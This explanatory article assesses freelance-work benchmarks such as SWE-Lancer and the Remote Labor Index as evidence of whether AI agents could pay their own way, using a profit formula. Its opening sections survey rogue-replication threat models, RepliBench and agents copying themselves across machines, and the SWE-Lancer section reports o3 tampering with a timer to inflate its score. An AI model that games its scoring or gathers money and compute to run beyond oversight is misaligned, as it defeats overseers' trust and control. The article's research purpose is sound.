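# Freelance and remote-work benchmarks as measures of AI agents' earning power

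## What it means for an AI agent to pay its own way

In work benchmarks for AI, researchers give an AI system jobs that people normally do for pay and judge the results by the standard a client or employer would apply. Three of them appeared in 2025. SWE-Lancer scores paid coding jobs with software tests. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whole freelance projects as a client would. GDPval compares a model's office work with an expert's. All three tie an AI system's output to paid human work, but they don't measure what the system would earn. No money changes hands in the tests, and a system that can do $1,000 worth of freelance work also costs money to run.

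It is therefore a separate question whether an AI system could cover its own costs without a human to select its jobs and check and repair its work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places this ability on a four-level scale. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. The system begins to pay its own way at Level 2, where it holds and spends its own funds and its expected revenue covers its running costs. Levels 3 and 4 add the ability to copy itself to new servers and to change its own methods.

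### Agents, scaffolds and tokens

A language model on its own only produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of possible actions. The model replies with text that names an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carries out the action on a computer, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the updated prompt to the model for the next step. In a freelance job, the loop would end with a deliverable, the finished files that the client receives.

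Model makers charge for both input and output tokens, each of which is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Because the scaffold keeps resending the history, the input soon far exceeds the output. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which describes agents for automated laboratory research, reports on one computational chemistry campaign that made 128 calls to language models. The calls used 6.18 million input tokens and 50,400 output tokens, or about 48,000 in and 400 out per call. About nine-tenths of the input came from a cache, a store of already processed text that providers usually sell at a discount. The models cost $7.08 in all, excluding the time of a human operator who checked on the work and prompted some of it.

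A better scaffold can reduce the cost of running an agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold for cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved scaffold needed. Such work, which evaluators call elicitation, matters for any estimate of earning power because it can change both a model's success rate and the cost of each attempt.

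An operator can buy access to a model from its maker, or download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody may copy, and run it on rented hardware. With bought access, the scaffold sends each prompt to the maker's servers, and the maker bills by the token and can close the account. With rented hardware, the operator usually pays by the hour, even when the machine is idle, but the maker can no longer withdraw the model. The hardware company can still switch off the machine, which stops the agent even if it has money in its wallet. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point of Level 2.

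### Where the question comes from

Interest in an agent's income predates the work benchmarks and grew out of attempts to measure how close AI systems were to keeping themselves running without help. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a cluster of four abilities. The first they listed was "make money", followed by using money or other resources to get more computing power, installing the model and its scaffold on new systems, and noticing when a strategy fails and trying another. The definition gives both freelance work and cybercrime as examples of making money, since illegal income could also cover server costs, but the work benchmarks include only lawful jobs. A system could meet the definition without being able to steal its own parameters from its developer, because the evaluators wanted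 to cover cases where the parameters had already leaked. The parameters of an open-weight model are available to anyone from the day of release.

None of the twelve tasks in that first evaluation required the agent to earn anything. The closest was setting up a Bitcoin wallet that could send and receive payments, and all four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, failed to finish it. In other tasks, the testers supplied an account with Amazon's cloud service, or an email account and a debit card. They deliberately made the tasks easier than the full ability, so that an agent that failed them could be presumed far from having it. Their agents completed only the easiest tasks. This design works well for ruling out an ability, but passing the tasks would have shown little about whether the agents could find a customer.

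METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with a threat model of "rogue replication", which describes how agents outside anyone's control might keep running and multiply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites METR's 2024 work, lists making money to fund operations as one component of autonomous replication, along with acquiring computing resources, maintaining copies and adapting to countermeasures. The money would pay for the machines that the copies run on. The survey adds that copies that earn money more efficiently would outcompete those that earn less.

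AISI turned the components into a benchmark, RepliBench, in 2025. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it. But AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. The two examples it describes are passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. An agent could pass both without having any income, because they test opening an account and spending from it.

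Replication research in 2026 has added more about how agents copy themselves than about how they earn money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports agents that spread through a chain of machines in different parts of the world. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at four AI companies, which concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Such agents would presumably run on the company's machines at its expense and need no income. An agent would have to pay its own costs only once it ran outside the company, whether it was released or escaped. In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

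Reviewers of this evidence have been cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" among the capabilities to track, but says that current capabilities, though growing, do not yet suffice for a loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. Their review stops at models from mid-2025, and the field moves quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months.

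Uuk and colleagues also give a reason why direct evidence may stay limited. A fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be one that no responsible researcher would run, and releasing an agent to support itself is an obvious example. Work benchmarks partly avoid this problem by letting researchers test, without releasing an agent, whether its work is good enough to sell.

### The account for a single bid

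Suppose an agent looks for work on a freelance platform. It spends something on each bid, wins some of the bids, attempts the jobs it wins, and gets paid when the client accepts the deliverable. Its expected profit is then:

Expected profit per bid = w × [a × P × (1 − f) − C] − B

The figures in the third column below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | Example | In the benchmarks |
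|---|---|---|---|
| w | Chance that a bid wins the job | 10% | Absent: researchers hand over every job |
| a | Acceptance rate: share of attempted jobs whose deliverable a paying client would accept | 30% | Measured, with tests or judges in the client's place |
| P | Price of the job | $100 | Present, at human prices |
| f | Platform's share of the price | 10% | Absent |
| C | Cost of one attempt | $9 | Usually absent |
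| B | Cost of one bid | $0.90 | Absent |

An accepted job brings in $90 after the platform's fee. Three in ten attempts are accepted, so the average attempt brings in $27, or $18 after subtracting its $9 cost. One bid in ten leads to a job, so the average bid brings in $1.80. Each bid costs 90 cents, which leaves the agent an average profit of 90 cents per bid.

The break-even acceptance rate, a*, is the value of a at which this profit is zero. Setting the formula to zero and moving B to the other side gives w × [a × P × (1 − f) − C] = B. Dividing by w and adding C gives a × P × (1 − f) = C + B/w, and so:

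a* = (C + B/w) / (P × (1 − f))

B/w is the average bidding cost of landing one job. In the example, ten bids at 90 cents cost $9, as much as the attempt itself, so a* is 18/90, or 20%. An agent with an acceptance rate of 15% would make an average of $4.50 per job won before bidding costs, but lose 45 cents per bid after them. If only one bid in a hundred succeeded, a* would be 110%, and the agent would lose money even if all its work were accepted.

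Part of this has a precedent in *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which defines the expected cost of one correct answer as the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. The cost of an attempt is the average number of tokens times the price per token, plus any other charges. With the example's numbers, an accepted deliverable costs $9/0.3, or $30. When bidding is free, the agent at least breaks even if this cost is no more than the price after fees. *Cost-of-Pass* assumes repeated, independent attempts at the same problem until one succeeds, but a freelancer whose work is rejected has usually lost the job, so the attempts have to be counted across different jobs.

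Qu and colleagues apply the condition to a day or a week instead of a single bid. Expected revenue over that period must at least equal the total cost of model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failures and retries. This handles the cost of a server that sits idle between jobs more naturally than the per-bid formula, where such costs have to be spread over the bids. However, their list has no separate entry for the cost of looking for work.

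The formula also simplifies in ways that favour the agent. It assumes that a rejected job costs the agent only the attempt, with no refund to pay and no bad review to lower w on later jobs. It multiplies an average acceptance rate by an average price, which is accurate only if the agent does equally well on cheap and expensive jobs. Suppose nine jobs pay $20 and one pays $820, for an average of $100. An agent that passes only the nine small jobs has an acceptance rate of 90%, so the formula gives earnings of $90 per job, when the agent actually earned $18 per job. Readers can make this mistake when a benchmark reports only a pass rate. Adding up the prices of the completed jobs avoids it.

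### Work, payment and profit

People often conflate three claims about an agent: that it does work worth money, that it gets paid for work, and that it covers its costs. A high benchmark score supports the first claim, since it concerns a and P. To get paid, the agent needs a client to choose it over other bidders, accept what it delivers, and send money to an account it can use. Showing that the agent covers its costs requires evidence of all that, plus figures for C and B.

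*Asking agents to make money to survive*, an informal blog post by Inverted Passion, describes an experiment in which two agents were told to earn money or run out of tokens, with a million tokens for every $100 they deposited. A second language model simulated the internet, the mailbox and the Bitcoin wallet. One agent found a site offering small image-reading jobs and submitted five answers in the hope of a $10 tip. No approval came, and after 50 turns it had spent tokens and earned nothing. The other agent, which believed it had only 10,000 tokens, rejected most jobs because they would use too many tokens, and it also earned nothing. Two runs are weak evidence, and both agents concluded early on that their world was a simulation. Since a model played the clients, the experiment doesn't show what real clients would pay for.

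An agent that gets paid can look successful even if it makes no profit. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They don't give the cost of the run, so it could have made a profit or a loss. They list the lack of benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together among the main obstacles to judging whether agents could support themselves.

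The same paper answers the objection that self-sufficiency is too hard by arguing that an agent need not be profitable at everything. It could be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only occasionally. This is consistent with the formula, because the acceptance rate only has to exceed a* on the jobs the agent bids for. An agent with a poor average could therefore support itself with the few kinds of job it does well. But with no supervisor to choose its jobs, it would have to judge in advance which kinds those are. The benchmarks assign the agent its jobs, so their headline scores do not measure this judgement.

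## Scoring paid coding jobs with software tests: SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test of AI models built from more than 1,400 past freelance programming jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs' original prices range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature, and total $1 million. A model's earnings are the sum of the prices of the tasks it completes.

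All the work came from one client, Expensify, which publishes the code for its expense-claims app and hires freelancers to fix and extend it. Expensify counts 1,488 tasks in the benchmark, which makes the average price about $670. It gives the lowest price as $250, not $50. The prices are what freelancers received for finishing the jobs. The benchmark includes no jobs that nobody managed to finish, though an agent on the open market would come across those too.

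### From posting to payout

*Getting Started*, Expensify's guide for new contributors, describes how a job usually proceeds. Expensify posts a description of a fault or a missing feature on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Once the post is labeled "Help Wanted", freelancers can send proposals. To write one, a freelancer has to reproduce the fault, trace it to particular files and lines of code, and explain what to change. A reviewer picks one proposal, and Expensify hires the freelancer who wrote it through Upwork.

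The freelancer starts coding only then, and submits the finished work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before it becomes part of the product. An experienced contributor and an Expensify engineer review it, and the freelancer makes the changes they ask for. If they approve the result, they merge it into the main version of the code. Expensify then releases it to users and waits at least seven days. If the change has caused no regressions, meaning faults in things that used to work, Expensify pays. If it has, the freelancer waits until seven days after the regressions are gone, according to Expensify's *Pull Requests*.

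Expensify promises to pay for "any accepted work", which here means that a proposal has won, two reviewers have approved the work, and it has been in use for a week without problems. SWE-Lancer separately tests two parts of this process, choosing a proposal and writing the code. The model never has to write a proposal that beats other people's or respond to a reviewer's comments.

### Code to write and proposals to choose

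OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a safety report released with two new models in April 2025, describes both kinds of task. In a coding task, the model receives the code from before the fix and the text of the issue, which includes steps to reproduce it and the behaviour the client wants. The model must then write a patch, a file of changes to the code. The evaluators apply the patch and run end-to-end tests, which operate the app through a web browser much as a user would. If the issue is that a chat window jumps whenever a message arrives, a test might open a chat, send a message and check that the window stays still. Professional engineers wrote the tests by hand for each task, and each set went through three independent reviews. The model earns the full price of the job if its patch passes and nothing otherwise.

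The model cannot see the tests while it works. OpenAI's July 2025 revision of the card gives an example of why the tests should stay hidden. When METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, such as by making the timer record an implausibly short time. An agent that could edit the tests for a freelance job might similarly earn benchmark dollars without fixing the client's bug.

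In a management task, the model receives the code and several proposals that freelancers submitted for the same issue, and it picks a proposal instead of writing code. Its answer is correct if it matches the choice of the manager who originally made the hire.

OpenAI publicly released part of the collection, called SWE-Lancer Diamond. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, an independent implementation, lists 198 coding tasks and 265 management tasks in the current version of this public set, but leaves out three of the coding tasks because of faults. It also quotes the original paper's results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which passed 8.0% of the coding tasks and 37.0% of the management tasks.

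### Scores from 2025 to 2026

When the benchmark came out in February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, about $403,000 of the $1 million. Even the best models failed most of the tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported results on the public set, then worth $500,800, with one attempt per task. OpenAI warned that scores might vary a lot between runs.

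OpenAI replaced the dataset in July 2025. According to a note in Miserendino and colleagues' *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, the new version runs without an internet connection, which removes a main source of variation in the results. The update also fixed several problems that had affected the dollar figures. The revised public set was worth $453,800, and OpenAI averaged its scores over three runs. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable.

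The latest figures in this section come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026). OpenAI still used the benchmark then, but had moved it to the appendix and featured other tests in the main text. The announcement gives pass rates for coding tasks only and no dollar amounts.

| Reported | Model | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full set, both kinds | $403,000 of $1 million |
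| February 2025 | GPT-4o | Public set | 8.0% of coding, 37.0% of management |
| April 2025 | o1 | Public set, management | $137,125 |
| April 2025 | o4-mini, no browsing | Public set, coding | $56,375 |
| July 2025 | o3, with browsing | Revised public set, coding | 55%, $76,250 |
| July 2025 | o3, no browsing | Revised public set, coding | $86,100 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Public set, coding | 74.6% |
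| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Public set, coding | 76.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Public set, coding | 81.4% |

Changes in the dataset cannot explain the rise from 8% to 81% in a year, at least if memorised answers contributed little. Anyone looking up scores elsewhere should check which tasks they cover. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer*, an online leaderboard, lists only four models, all with scores reported by the models' makers. It gives GPT-4o 32.6%, which matches neither of the original pass rates.

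OpenAI says its results are probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold or other elicitation could raise them. Some evidence for this comes from o4-mini, which earned at most $14,250 on management tasks in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in the original card that the model often misdiagnosed the bug and so chose the wrong proposal, but in the revised card it wrote that the model failed to follow the submission format. If the second explanation is right, the model might have earned much more with a few more lines of instruction.

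Reasoning effort and tools also affect scores. OpenAI ran all three models in the 2026 comparison at their highest reasoning effort, which usually uses more tokens and costs more. By default, the Inspect Evals version gives the agent a tool that rebuilds the app, starts it and runs the browser tests. The tool performs the same operations as the final scoring but handles the output differently. This is like a freelancer having a client who will rerun the problem whenever asked.

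Retries can inflate a score beyond what an agent would achieve in paid work. Inspect Evals can run each task several times and count it as solved if any attempt passes. With three independent attempts per task and a 40% chance of success on each, an agent would get credit for 1 − 0.6³, or about 78% of the tasks. A freelancer can also write three patches, but must choose which one to submit without seeing the client's hidden tests. An unsupervised agent's acceptance rate would be closer to 40%, unless it can reliably tell its good patches from its bad ones. OpenAI's published scores count single attempts, so they avoid this problem.

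### Money for choosing a proposal

OpenAI stresses that dollars earned is "not an estimate", since the prices are what freelancers were actually paid, but the management tasks make the total a poor guide to what a model could earn. The price of a management task is what the freelancer got for carrying out the winning proposal. A model that picks the same proposal is credited with that whole amount without writing any code, though no client would pay as much for choosing a proposal as for carrying it out.

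Management tasks are also easier to get right by luck. A random guess among four proposals would be correct a quarter of the time and earn about a quarter of the money, while a random patch would earn nothing.

If GPT-4o's original pass rates held on the current public set, it would complete about 16 of the 198 coding tasks and 98 of the 265 management tasks, so about six in seven of its successes would come from choosing proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $403,000 also comes from both kinds of task, and Expensify reports that models did better at management than at coding. The February 2025 headline therefore overstated how much paid coding the best model could do.

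Combining coding and management earnings also distorts rankings. In April 2025, o1 had the highest management earnings, at $137,125, nearly twice the roughly $70,600 that o4-mini earned from both kinds of task. o1 would therefore have had a higher total than o4-mini even if none of its code had worked. The coding score is more relevant to whether an agent could get freelance work, so the February 2026 results are more useful than the original headline, even though they aren't in dollars.

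### Weighting tasks by price

A pass rate can misstate earnings when tasks pay different amounts, and pay varies widely in SWE-Lancer. One $32,000 feature adds as much to the dollar total as 640 bug fixes at $50 each.

Pass rate and earnings can rank models differently. In OpenAI's revised results, the version of o3 with the highest coding pass rate, 55%, earned $76,250. That version could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse unsafe requests. The version OpenAI planned to release, tested without browsing, passed fewer tasks but earned $86,100. The difference of almost $10,000 does not necessarily reflect a general advantage, because OpenAI averaged three runs, and completing a single $30,000 job in one of them would be enough to produce it.

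These figures also suggest that o3 did better on cheap jobs than on expensive ones. It passed about 109 of the 198 coding tasks, or 55%, at an average price of $700. The average price across the whole revised public set, including management tasks, is about $980. If coding tasks have the same average, all 198 are worth about $194,000, and o3 earned only 39% of that. The true average for coding tasks may differ from $980, but it would have to be about $700 for o3's share of the money to match its pass rate. If GPT-5.3-Codex's failures are also concentrated among expensive jobs, its share of the money is lower than 81.4%.

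The dollar total is also an imperfect forecast, because when a few large jobs make up much of the money, a model's earnings depend heavily on whether it happens to pass them. For an agent that has to pay a server bill every month, that variation matters as well as the average. Pass rates for separate price ranges would be more useful to it than either summary figure.

### One codebase, open to the public

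All of SWE-Lancer's tasks come from a single app, Expensify's, which is written mainly in JavaScript and TypeScript. The scores are good evidence of how well an agent can fix and extend that app, but weaker evidence of how well it can do freelance programming in general. Expensify is also an unusually organised client. Its issues list steps to reproduce the fault and describe the desired behaviour, whereas a less experienced client might write only that the page looks wrong.

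However, a single codebase is less of a limitation for an agent that has to support itself, because such an agent could survive on a narrow line of work, as the previous section noted. One client with a steady supply of well-described jobs might be enough, and an operator could tune the scaffold to that client's code. But the agent would compete for those jobs with every other agent whose operator did the same, and Expensify's guide allows newcomers only one job at a time until their first pull request is merged.

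A more serious worry is that a model with web access could look up the answers. Expensify does this work publicly on GitHub, where anyone can see the proposals, the manager's choice and the finished code. OpenAI acknowledges the risk, but says it inspected its 2025 models' runs by hand and found none searching for solutions to specific tasks.

Inspecting a model's web searches cannot show whether it saw the answers during training. That risk grows with time, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a year after the benchmark. The same announcement reports that the model scored 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that OpenAI describes as more resistant to contamination than an older test. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, the score rose by 6.8 points on SWE-Lancer but only 1.2 on SWE-Bench Pro. This difference could mean that the newer model had memorised some of Expensify's fixes, that SWE-Bench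 Pro is harder, or that the model had improved most at web development. Testing models on Expensify jobs posted after their training ended would help to distinguish memorisation from skill.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Expensify pays for code that its reviewers merge, and they may reject a patch that fixes the bug but is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or makes later changes more difficult. End-to-end tests catch few of these problems because the app can behave the same despite them.

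METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark, which uses issues from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of those. METR used this figure to correct for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. Some rejected patches had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't properly fix the issue.

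If the same were true of SWE-Lancer, GPT-5.3-Codex's 81.4% would correspond to an acceptance rate of about 41%. An agent that needed 60% to break even would make money at 81.4% but lose money at 41%. This estimate is rough. SWE-Lancer's tests exercise the whole app and may catch more functional faults than the tests METR studied. The newest model METR studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas Expensify freelancers can. METR also thinks that better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the remaining problems.

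Some benchmarks now score patches partly on whether they meet a reviewer's standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source maintainers to write tasks from their own projects and define what they would merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works on its own in an isolated environment. Tests check that its patch works and breaks nothing else. Other checks cover whether the patch changes only what it needs to, and whether the agent's own tests fail on the old, faulty code, as they should. A language model judges qualities such as readability. The maintainer marks some of the criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Other patches get a weighted score across all the criteria.

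One task was to route every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, but if a programmer later changed where the function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero, although it would have passed a test of the program's output. A paying client would have good reason to object if it were a company that expects to maintain its code for years, but someone who needs a script for one afternoon probably wouldn't notice.

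Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, sets a higher standard than the previous version. It has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also leaves more of the requirements for the agent to infer. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough agent should find and fix both. This matters for unsupervised work because, in Cognition's experience, models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, so people have to step in.

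Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These average scores may understate the acceptance rate. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero and one that clears them all scores at most 100%, so the share that clears them all must be at least as high as the average. By the maintainers' criteria, Opus 5.5 therefore produced mergeable work at least 45.5% of the time. FrontierCode has no prices, so nobody can convert that share into dollars.

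The gap between models was also wider on the stricter version. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 44.2% and 17.7%. An operator who chose Kimi K3 over Opus 5.5 so that the model's maker could not cut the agent off would give up about 10 percentage points on version 1.1 and about 28 on version 2.0, which is more than half of Opus 5.5's score.

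## Judging whole freelance projects as a client would: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a much wider range of freelance work than SWE-Lancer and FrontierCode, which cover only programming. Its projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and sound effects. Software can't easily test whether a logo looks professional, so people decide whether a client would accept each deliverable. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, published the benchmark in October 2025. At the time, the best agent matched the human professional's work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%.

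### Buying finished work from freelancers

To collect projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) posted jobs on Upwork and recruited 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. This gave them 550 projects. After several rounds of review to remove incomplete or unsuitable projects, they had a final set of 240. A few dozen of these came from outside Upwork, mostly work found online and used with its makers' permission.

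Each project consists of a brief, the input files a freelancer would need, and the professional's finished deliverable. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. The researchers published 10 projects and kept the other 230 private so that the answers would not end up in future models' training data.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60. The prices total $143,991, and the most expensive project accounts for $22,500 of that, or almost 16%.

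The freelancers reported the prices themselves. Most are what a client paid, but some are what the freelancer would consider a fair price for making the work again. About 5% of the projects have no price. The researchers think the prices are, if anything, too low for today's market, because they didn't adjust them for inflation. But the prices may instead be too high. Dividing the average price by the average hours gives about $22 an hour, whereas the same freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over an average of 2,341 hours, or roughly $10 an hour. This crude comparison suggests that the freelancers sold samples of their better-paid work or remembered the prices as higher than they were.

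### Work that the benchmark leaves out

The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. It also excludes jobs whose results take time to show, such as improving placement in search results, because a client can't tell on delivery day whether the work succeeded. Evaluators had to be able to view every deliverable in a web browser, which ruled out desktop apps and back-end (server-side) development.

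RLI excluded content writing for a different reason. AI systems could already do many of the writing jobs, so including them would have revealed little about the systems' limits. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it means the automation rate is not an estimate of how much freelance work agents can do. An agent that needed money would presumably start with writing and code, where agents are strong, and RLI leaves out much of that work.

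In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the selection of projects favours work with visual output. They expect RLI to take longer to saturate than the two other benchmarks they reviewed, partly because AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text.

Leaving out client contact makes the projects easier than real ones. The researchers checked that every brief was complete, and the standard prompt tells the agent, "Do not ask any questions." A real client might forget to mention the size of a poster or change their mind after seeing a draft. Brand and Burnham make this criticism of all three benchmarks, since in each one the agent receives a single fixed prompt and submits its work once. They also note that RLI gives the agent all the information it needs and nothing irrelevant.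 They find this more realistic for freelance projects, which come with less background, than for office jobs, which are usually messier. The lack of client contact could also lower an agent's score, because a freelancer usually gets a chance to fix a flawed first draft, while an agent in RLI fails the project.

### Deciding whether a client would accept the work

An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and the professional's deliverable, and then examines the agent's deliverable. They give it one of three ratings:

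1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or its quality is much lower, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Ratings of 2 and 3 count as success. Three evaluators judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. They have up to 20 minutes but took 11.4 on average, partly because they can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. If the professional's version has minor faults or lacks something unimportant, the evaluators forgive the same shortcomings in the agent's.

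The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project but dropped them because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judgement when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more informative. They re-examined every deliverable that the evaluators had passed, to remove mistaken successes. Two of them also rechecked comparisons from 50 random projects and found none in which the evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. With a sample of 50, this shows only that such mistakes affect no more than 5.8% of cases, with 95% confidence. That limit is more than twice the best score of 2025, so the true score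 could have been several points higher.

The automation rate also differs from the acceptance rate in the profit formula. A real client sees only one deliverable and might accept something slightly worse than a professional's work, particularly at a lower price. But a builder who works from a floor plan for a month may discover errors that an evaluator misses in 11 minutes. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the evaluators learned to think like a customer with money at stake rather than judge by superficial qualities. Comparing the evaluators' verdicts with those of the original clients would show whether the evaluators are too strict or too lenient.

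### Automation rate, Elo, dollars earned and autoflation

The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that an agent completes successfully. Most agents fail almost every project, and the automation rate can't show which of them came closer to succeeding, so the researchers also use Elo, a rating system from chess. Evaluators compare two agents' deliverables for the same project and choose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both already are. Human professionals have a fixed rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. In October 2025, an agent called Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. Clients don't pay for work that is only close to acceptable, so Elo is more useful for tracking progress than for estimating income.

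Dollars earned is the sum of the human prices of the completed projects, as in SWE-Lancer. Mazeika and colleagues call the $143,991 for completing every project a "profit", but it is revenue because they subtract no costs.

Autoflation does take the cost of AI work into account. It measures how much cheaper the whole set of projects would become if a buyer used AI wherever it succeeds at a lower price than the human:

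Autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the human price of a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest AI attempt that succeeded. If no agent succeeded, A is infinite and the buyer pays the human price. The sums run over all projects. Suppose there are three projects, priced at $100, $200 and $700, and an agent completes only the first, at a cost of $2. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $902, so autoflation is 9.8%.

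The measure favors AI in one respect. For each project, it counts the cost of only the cheapest successful attempt by any agent tested, so if one agent out of six succeeds, the five failed attempts add nothing to the cost. A buyer could save that much only by knowing in advance which agent to use for each project and when to hire a person instead.

### What agents could and couldn't finish in 2025

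One client wanted two Halloween-themed Facebook adverts that included photos of its recipes, the words "SPOOKTACULAR SALE" and a discount code. Manus completed this project using an image generator. The job suits such a tool well because it requires only two flat pictures and the client had already written the text.

Another project required five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, showing features such as a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery. The agent received photos and had to deliver the videos and the 3D models. According to Brand and Burnham, the professional reported spending 60 hours on it. GPT-5's attempt failed. In a separate project, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to produce a one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company, which had to match a recorded voice-over.

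Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that evaluators described in roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have more than one.

| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

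An agent could in principle catch many of the incomplete and corrupt deliverables by opening each file and comparing it with the brief before handing it in, as a human supervisor would almost without thinking. The researchers found that many failures happened because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or using it.

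The successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and data. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos, wrote reports and programmed interactive charts.

### Small jobs and little money in October 2025

All the agents in the original evaluation scored very low. The third column below shows each rate as a number of projects out of 240, and the last column shows the dollars earned divided by that number.

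| Agent | Automation rate | Projects | Dollars earned | Average per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | $105 |

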